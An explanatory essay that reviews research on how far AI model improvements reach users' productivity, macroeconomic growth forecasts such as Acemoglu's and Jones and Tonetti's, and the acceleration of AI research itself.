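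He and colleagues attribute most of the gain at their company to developers' accumulated use of AI, which seems to suggest that the gain came from practice. But they measured that use by the number of lines AI had written for each developer, which also grows faster when a better model arrives. They could not isolate the effect of new models. A made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The same problem could affect the jump after Opus 4.5, so it is plausible but not established that better models played a role.

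There is good reason to think the code review bottleneck is temporary. The company moved most reviewing to AI in less than a year, without an obvious drop in quality. It did this by changing its rules about who reviews what, and other companies could do the same.

Whether people should review AI-written code is disputed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two sides. One believes human review keeps software companies from realising AI's promised gains. StrongDM, a software company on this side, tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The other side wants people to remain accountable at every step. The study also warns that a flood of changes can tire reviewers until they skim or skip the work.

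The main question is whether AI reviewers catch the mistakes that careful people would have caught. If an AI reviewer makes the same kinds of mistake as the AI that wrote the code, its automatic approval adds little safety, and the problems it misses will appear only after months or years. The company's records cover too short a period to resolve this question.

Limited demand for apps is more likely to last. A better model can make an app more useful, but people still have the same number of hours to use it. If all developers released twice as much, their releases would still compete for roughly the same total amount of attention.

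### The steps that stay with people

People still have to decide what they want. An agent can propose ten designs for a product, but the firm has to choose one and bear the loss if customers don't like it. This choice matters more when products are cheaper to build, as the thousands of new apps without users suggest. A better model can help research customers, but it can't learn from the firm's files which of two good products the owners would rather sell.

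In many countries, the law also allows only a licensed professional to prescribe certain drugs or sign off a company's accounts. A more capable model doesn't change that rule, but it can prepare the case so that the professional decides sooner. How much the rule slows the work depends on how seriously professionals take the duty. Signing after five seconds adds little delay but also gives little protection, much like the silent approvals at the software company.

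Firms choose which permissions to give an agent. A firm may let an agent prepare a payment but not send it, or write code but not install it on the computers that serve customers. Suppose a manager spends $2 worth of time approving each payment and catches every error, and a wrong payment would cost $10,000. Approval is then worth its cost as long as more than one payment in 5,000 would go wrong. If the model improves from 99% to 99.9% correct, the manager's work doesn't change, because one payment in 1,000 is still wrong. Dropping the approval makes sense only once the model is about 99.98% correct, and the firm then saves all the time the manager spent on approvals at once.

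A firm can more easily drop approval for actions it can undo. If it could recover all but $100 of a mistaken payment, approval would stop being worthwhile at 98%. A firm can therefore delegate more to its current model by making mistakes cheaper to reverse.

People also have to check whatever no automatic test covers. A program can test whether an invoice adds up, but not whether customers will understand it. The experts in *GDPval* needed nearly two hours per review because they were judging finished professional work by eye. Each new test lets an agent find and fix more of its own mistakes before a person looks. But writing good tests requires knowing what the result should be, so some of the work shifts from checking results to specifying them.

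### When should the AI ask for help?

Few of these steps come at a fixed point in the work. An agent that interrupts too often wastes people's time, but one that never does may spend hours building on a wrong assumption. How much a person contributes will therefore depend partly on whether the agent involves them at the right times.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small maze. An AI model and a person each had a figure in the maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn. Each turn, the model decided whether to move its own figure, ask the person to move in a direction it recommended, or leave the move to the person. The researchers varied the starting positions so that the person's route was two steps shorter than the model's, two steps longer or equally long.

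When first tested alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B each solved at least 98% of the mazes within ten moves, and the older Command R solved 22%. The table shows how often each model involved the person on the first move.

| | Person's route longer | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
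| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person mainly when it helped. Command R involved the person more often, on 42.5% of first moves compared with about 28% for each of the others, but its choice depended little on whether it or the person was closer. Counting requests for help would not reveal that Command R often asked at the wrong times.

The strong models still took the first move themselves in about a fifth of the cases where the person had the better route. No model ever let the person choose the direction on the first move. In a maze this did little harm, because the models could see the whole layout while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

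The evidence is thin. The four people who played all wrote the study, and four models are too few to show whether general ability caused the better choices. Qwen's choices exactly matched GPT-5.6 Sol's on the first move, so being stronger overall made no visible difference among models that could already solve the maze.

The maze also made it unusually easy for the model to tell when a person could help, because it could calculate both distances from the map. At work, people are often most useful because they know something the AI can't see. The purchasing manager's agent can't tell whether the manager knows about a supplier's late deliveries, so it would have to ask the manager to find out whether asking was worthwhile.

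## What does partial transfer imply for productivity and growth?

Anyone who forecasts what AI will add to the economy has to assume how much of each new model's improvement will reach the people who use it. Merali's projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years shows where that assumption enters. It multiplies three numbers:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

- 0.199 is the share of tasks in the economy that language models could make much faster.
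- 1.751 is the average gain in output per hour on those tasks, or 175%.
- 0.57 is labour's share of the cost of those tasks, because AI in this calculation saves people's time but not machinery or buildings.

### Where the 20% comes from

The 175% figure is based on the experiment's estimate that people with AI produced 81% more per minute. Merali assumes that new models will cut the time for a task by 8% a year, so after five years a task takes 66% as long as with current models. Dividing 1.813 by 0.66 gives about 2.75 times the output of someone without AI, a gain of 175%. The projection uses this fifth-year gain as the average for the decade.

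If new models saved no more time than current ones, the formula would give 9% instead of 20%, so slightly more than half of the projected gain depends on future improvements reaching workers. The 8% was measured on people at work, so it already excludes any improvement they failed to use, but the projection assumes that their task times will keep falling by 8% every year. A task that takes 25 minutes by hand would take 14 with current models, 9 in five years and 6 in ten. Someone who needs eight minutes to read the documents and decide what to recommend could not finish in six.

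The 8% may also be too high, because the calculation behind it included people without AI. A less certain estimate, based on training compute alone, is 4.8% a year, and with that figure the formula gives 15%.

The formula can also give impossible results. Labour on the exposed tasks makes up 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%, of the economy's costs. If AI did all of that work for nothing and the mix of tasks stayed fixed, the same resources could produce at most 12.8% more. A gain of 20% would require a strong shift towards the tasks that AI has made cheap, but Merali assumes that the mix doesn't change.

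The formula is based on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, under which the input should be the saving in cost, not the gain in output. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. Entering this saving of 0.64 instead of the output gain of 1.751 lowers the projection from 20% to 7.2%.

The starting figure matters even more. The 81% is based on average earnings per minute, but average time per task was only 6% lower with AI. A 6% time saving on the exposed tasks would raise productivity by 0.7%.

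### Acemoglu's smaller number

Merali took the formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used it to reach a far lower figure. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as 1.1% to 1.6%, which is higher because it includes the investment that AI encourages.

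Acemoglu assumed a saving of 27%, based on early studies of call-centre staff and of people doing writing tasks. He also multiplied by 0.23, his estimate of the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within the decade:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

His result would have been 3.1% without the 0.23. Merali leaves it out, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. The next table shows Merali's projection with the 0.23 included.

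| Further time saved each year on exposed tasks | Merali's formula | Using the saving in cost | Using the saving in cost, with 23% of exposed tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| 4.8% | 15.0% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| 8% | 19.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |

The assumption about new models changes the total by a factor of about two in the first column but only 1.4 in the others. Once a task takes half as long as before, less of its cost is left to save. The share of tasks that firms find worth automating then matters more than how much AI speeds up each one.

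Neither 23% nor 100% is a good estimate of that share for chatbots. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for one task. A chatbot needs no such investment, but people still have to check its work, and a firm may have to reorganise before the time saved is useful. Better models could also raise the share by making AI reliable enough for tasks where checking its work currently takes more time than using it saves. A forecast that holds the share fixed misses this effect.

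The share of exposed tasks is uncertain too. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected impact of generative AI on future productivity growth* uses the same approach but estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. Using that estimate would almost double each total in the table, all else equal.

Acemoglu thought that even 0.71% might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. This fits the experiments in which people gained most from a better model when they could see at once whether a change had helped.

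*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the calculation is presented as covering all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important ones. Merali also notes that faster research could make the true gain much larger.

### When one task holds up another

Anthropic has calculated how much such estimates shrink if the tasks within a job depend on one another. The January 2026 edition of its *Economic Index* used a million conversations from its chatbot and a million requests that companies' software had sent to Claude through its API. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person alone and with AI. By these estimates, people in the chatbot data completed tasks that required a high-school education nine times as fast with AI, and they completed tasks that required a college degree twelve times as fast.

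Weighted by wages, these speed-ups implied that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, or about 20% in total. Merali's total is also about 20%, but Anthropic's figure allows for additional investment as well.

Anthropic then reduced its estimate of the time saved on each task to account for how often Claude succeeded at it. It also assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in a job, instead of 1, so that tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from the tasks it does.

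| Percentage points added to yearly growth | Chatbot data | API data |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Success rates matter much less when slow tasks limit the gain from speeding up others. Suppose an employee spends half the day on tasks that AI makes nine times as fast, but Claude succeeds at only half of them. Anthropic's method then lowers the speed-up from nine times to three. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the employee's output falls from 3.0 to 1.7 times its level without AI. If the elasticity is 0.5, output falls only from 1.8 to 1.5 times that level, because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up already limited the gain.

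For the same reason, a faster model would add little to this employee's output. Assuming Claude always succeeds, a new version that made the same tasks 18 times as fast, instead of nine, would raise output by only 5%. A version that instead made half of the remaining work nine times as fast would raise output by 67%. The value of the next model therefore depends mainly on whether it can help with tasks that people still do unaided.

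The figures in the table depend heavily on which tasks Anthropic counted. It included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a threshold it chose to reproduce its previous result. Lowering the threshold to 15 would have raised the unadjusted figure from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. The figures also rely on an AI model's estimates of time savings, and METR's 2025 trial with developers showed how wrong even people's estimates of their own time can be.

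The adjusted figures may still be too high because the elasticity of 0.5 applies only within each occupation. If programmers write code faster but another team can't test it faster, the calculation still includes the programmers' gain, even though software releases have grown far more slowly than the amount of code.

### An economy of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weakest-link idea to the whole economy. Their main equation combines the output of all tasks:

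Y = Z × (∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is total output, and Yᵢ is the output of task i.
- αᵢ is the importance of task i. The integral sign means adding up over all tasks.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3.
- Z covers other influences on productivity, such as better products.

Firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as a machine. People and machines don't share a task, so if an AI writes a memo and a manager checks it, writing and checking are two tasks. The limits on pass-through then appear as tasks that stay with people.

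A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at no less than 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, however much the existing machines improved.

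The equation also shows how little perfect AI would add if it could do only some tasks. If machines could do a share s of the economy's work without limit and at no cost, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The next table applies this formula to software (about 2% of GDP), all cognitive work (estimated at a third), and 95% of the economy.

| Work that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
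|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, because the other two thirds of the economy's work, which people and existing machines share, would limit output. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

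### Two simulated futures

To simulate growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of the economy's output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They assume that people's own productivity at a task grows by only 0.5% a year.

In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across private business, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

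In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is 4.2% when the simulation starts in 2020, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can reach infinite income, so this result means growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.

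In the private-business simulation, the paths with and without tasks that must stay with people forever look the same for about 75 years. Eventually, growth explodes if machines can take over every task, but falls back towards 0.5% a year if people have to keep 3% of them.

The historical data behind these simulations is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them at various dates, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' yearly advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The paper is also a draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change.

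### Why others expect explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that much faster growth is plausible. Their argument depends on AI replacing people rather than helping them. An economy can't double its workforce in a few years, but it can double its stock of chips and robots. If machines can do every task, more machines mean proportionally more output, and part of that output can be used to build still more machines. Until then, the tasks that still need people limit growth.

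*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's growth model, includes a similar loop. Spending on computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

Despite their different forecasts, the two sides partly agree. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes if machines can take over every task. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling reasons explosive growth might not happen. But they argue that automation would be slow only if fully automating the economy took far more computing power and data than AI needs to start speeding up growth.

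The main assumption on which they part is how quickly machines will take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test for their central case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The 0.5% is people's own improvement, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3% is the initial growth of total output. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes even with a constant population.

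The private-business simulation starts with an x of 1.7%, which puts Φ just below 1. The computer simulation starts with an x of 4%, which gives a Φ of about 2. Φ reaches 1 when x is about 1.75%, so a small error in ChatGPT's account of the past could move private business above 1.

The timing also depends on the choice of x, the share of people's remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. If x stays at 1.7%, people would still do half of their present tasks after 40 years. At 4%, they would reach that point after 17 years. For AI to take over 95% of those tasks within ten years, x would have to be about 26%.

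Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

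In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' view that such bottlenecks seriously limit growth. The elasticity of substitution between tasks also matters because it determines how much output rises before the last tasks are automated. But a low elasticity doesn't rule out explosive growth if those last tasks are automated quickly.

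Experiments that measure pass-through can't determine what x will be, because they show how well people use a better model while they remain involved, not how soon firms will stop involving them. Low pass-through could speed up automation, since it gives employers a reason to let AI do the whole task. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of code changes reviewed by a person fell by about a quarter in little more than a year. The fast-growth view depends on something similar happening every year across most kinds of work, including manual and licensed work.

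### What firms and official statistics show

Most firms have so far reported no productivity gain from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives saw no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, according to NBER's summary of the survey, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The estimated average gain was 0.29%.

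The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. That is several times what Acemoglu's estimate implies, but well below Anthropic's unadjusted 1.8 points.

Another survey was more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. Both surveys rely on executives' own judgement, and few firms can compare their results with what would have happened without AI.

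National figures show no clear jump either. US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) comes from the same release, but it is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

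Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. That improvement can't all be due to chatbots, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Growth over the latest year was also no faster than the average since 2019.

These figures can test only the highest forecasts. If AI were already adding 1.8 points a year, growth without it would have been only 0.3%, which is unlikely. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.07 points a year, too little to detect in these figures. The latest release revised second-quarter growth from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision changes growth for the whole year by almost 0.2 points, more than twice the effect he predicts.

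Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whom Jones and Tonetti cite, questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at an estimate in between, 0.7 points a year. The latest figures could include an effect of that size, but nobody could distinguish it from the effects of other causes by looking at the total.

### Little use, small gains or missing statistics?

Three different causes could explain why the measured effect is so small, and a better model would help with only some of them.

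People may not use AI much. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. NBER's figure for American employees is about 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Even if people produced 81% more during those 1.8 hours, as in Merali's estimate, their weekly output would rise by only 3.6%.

Limited use can't be the whole explanation, because 3.6% is still twelve times the 0.29% that executives reported. A smaller gain per hour of use could explain the rest. In Merali's experiment, the average times with and without AI imply about 7% more output per hour, which would raise weekly output by 0.3%. The close match with the survey is partly luck, since the difference in average times could be due to chance and people used AI less at the start of the three years. But little use and a small average saving are enough to produce a gain as low as the executives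 reported.

Gains can also disappear between the individual and the firm. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, which describes research commissioned by a technology company, reports that gains shrink at each step from task to job to organisation to economy. Only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, and only 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from it.

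Official statistics may miss some of the benefit. If a consultant uses AI to write a better report and charges the same fee, measured output doesn't change unless statisticians adjust for quality. Free AI help with a tax form at home adds nothing to GDP. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work also records the staff time as a cost long before it sees any extra output.

The 89% of executives who saw no effect were judging their own firms, so flaws in how GDP is measured can't explain their answers. But executives may overlook time that employees save and keep for themselves. For example, this may have happened in the trial with 7,137 office workers, where active AI users saved two hours a week on email. That is 5% of a working week, and saving it could make the job less tiring without raising the firm's output.

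These causes have different implications for the next model. If people save a lot of time whenever they use AI but rarely use it, output will grow as they use it more, even if the models stop improving. If they use it often and gain little, a model whose work needs less checking could make a large difference. If they already gain a lot that nobody records, a forecast of measured GDP should leave that gain out.

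Comparing firms by how much they use AI would help to tell these causes apart. But Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more, and those firms may have been more productive before they adopted it. Researchers would need to follow the same firms over time and record hours worked as well as output. Ideally, some of the firms would be chosen at random to get a better model first.

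## Does working with people slow AI research itself?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates because better machines take over more tasks, including the research that improves machines. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models to help build the next ones. If their researchers can't use all of a model's advantage, later models will take longer to arrive.

A better model can speed up AI research by writing code faster, which lets researchers run more experiments. More results, and the model's help interpreting them, can lead to better decisions about which ideas to pursue. Good ideas then make the next model cheaper to train or more capable. People can slow this process when they review code, choose experiments or decide which results to trust. Limited computing power can slow it too, because every experiment needs chips, however quickly its code is written.

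### Three measures that people often confuse

The share of the work that AI does, staff productivity and the speed of progress can give very different numbers for the same project. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks without AI. Staff spend four weeks writing code, two weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four weeks waiting for experiments to run.

| Weeks | Coding | Deciding | Waiting | Staff time | Total |
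|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| AI makes coding four times as fast | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| AI makes coding instant | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Coding four times as fast, half as many experiments | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the second row, AI might write 90% of the code. The project then needs three weeks of staff time instead of six, so staff productivity doubles, but the project finishes only 1.4 times as fast. Staff could start another project while they wait, but it would need the same chips.

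The last two rows compare two possible successors to that model. One makes coding instant, which saves one week. The other codes no faster but chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, which saves two weeks. Better research decisions can therefore make up for a shortage of computing power, while faster coding cannot.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The most detailed figures on automated research come from AI companies describing their own staff and products. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, up from the low single digits before its coding agent launched in February 2025. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude itself, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

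The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trials showed that developers can badly misjudge such gains.

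Anthropic has also tested how well its models make research decisions. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The suggestion from the best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview in April 2026 was judged better 64% of the time.

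Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so those percentages don't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares models on the same moments.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for about three quarters of all working time, but an hour of agent time may produce much more or less than an hour of human time.

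Over six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents may not be the only cause.

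### Why a fourfold gain for staff is a smaller gain in progress

Neither company claims that its research is advancing as fast as these numbers are rising. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind them because research has many possible bottlenecks. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and says human code review has become a new bottleneck. Its staff now also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

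*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of how such limits interact. A team can draft four pieces of work a day, review five and integrate nine, so it finishes four. If it doubles its drafting, it finishes only five. If it also raises its reviewing to eight, it finishes eight. Faster review therefore adds three pieces a day, but only after drafting has improved.

Even the step from code to staff productivity is disputed. METR's Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code means researchers at Anthropic are more than twice as productive, if each line is worth as much as before. One way to get a figure of about that size is to assume that coding is a third of the job and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest is one, in which case productivity rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. But if the average line is now worth half as much, the factor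 is only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The average could easily have fallen that far, since staff now use Claude for cleanup and exploratory tools that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

How much a rise in staff productivity speeds up research depends on how much of the research consists of staff effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule from economics. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much output rises when the company has 1% more of that input. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 1% more staff effort would raise total research effort by about a third of 1%. On that figure, staff who became four times as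 productive would raise total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

The gain would be even smaller if extra staff effort helps little without extra experiments. Researchers have tried to measure how well staff effort and experiments substitute for each other in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work with its Astra models, and within a week the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59%. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If the company had been short of ideas or people to test them, more of those chips would probably have stood idle. But researchers may have just made their existing experiments larger, which takes little thought and may achieve little.

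### When would progress feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no researchers or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better algorithms produce better models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. But the easy improvements run out, so each new one takes more effort than the last.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

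(return to research) × (research effort gained from a better model) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

- The return to research is the growth of *algorithmic efficiency* divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model of the same ability takes less computing power to train. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1.
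- For the capability gained from better algorithms, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score.
- Nobody has measured how much research effort a better model adds, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

With a return of 1, research effort has to rise by 1% after every 1% gain in efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. Each 1% gain makes the model 0.065 points better, so a one-point improvement must raise research effort by 1/0.065, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

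To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%, which is below the threshold. Research effort would have had to grow roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach it.

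They call this a rough calculation, and other plausible inputs change the answer. The first row of this table gives their result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption in their formula.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Staff effort is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
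| All of the staff's gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% over those points |

The tenfold growth is the highest estimate the paper lists. The third row corrects for a mismatch between Anthropic's poll, which asked about people's own output, and the condition, which concerns all research effort, including experiments. The last row matters because the benefit of better models has probably grown. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore fall below the threshold even if the recent gain is above it.

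If the result is below the threshold, AI can still speed up progress, but the boost from better models would fade unless the company kept adding people or chips, as all the large AI companies have been doing.

A result above the threshold might not last either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, but even unlimited improvement couldn't cut it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speedup like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check an improvement, such as when the goal is to make a program run faster. They also think progress on such tasks could speed up without models becoming much better at most other work.

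### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest independent test of research judgement. It used the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

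The agents handled the engineering. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' ideas resembled the original researchers' own early approaches, and the trouble came when those ideas ran into difficulties. One question was how to detect that the data a model receives have changed since its training. The agent working on it tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. One of the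 original researchers called this conclusion "a huge leap".

More resources would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

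A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions, although it used up its whole budget in about two days. So the failures were not limited to Claude or the software around it.

In a much more successful experiment at Anthropic, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of a known performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, according to Anthropic. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

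The score is probably the main reason for the difference. An agent that can see its score rise or fall can use it to decide when to abandon an idea. The NeurIPS questions had no score, so the agents had to judge the quality of their own work.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team has published the reviews so that others can check them. It could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

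### More output than a team could evaluate

If agents can't yet judge research, people have to, and they may not keep up. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, asked 12 applied AI researchers in three teams to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. The teams could use Claude, ChatGPT and other tools. An observer in each team noted what happened to the AI's output.

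The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output as it was and changed five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Members of two teams independently wrote that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting" the results. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, where a mistake would have been hardest to undo.

The teams also found it hard to combine their work. Each researcher had a private conversation with a model, and colleagues could not see what the model had assumed or left out. In one team, Claude drafted a summary full of unexplained acronyms that the other members struggled to understand. When asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

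This is weak evidence about normal research. A deadline of 100 minutes would leave little time for checking even without AI, and there was no comparison group. People may still have evaluated the outputs in the 27 cases with missing records, either privately or while the observers were too busy to write it down. But the teams' complaints match the code review bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff have far more time.

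### A lasting limit or a brief one?

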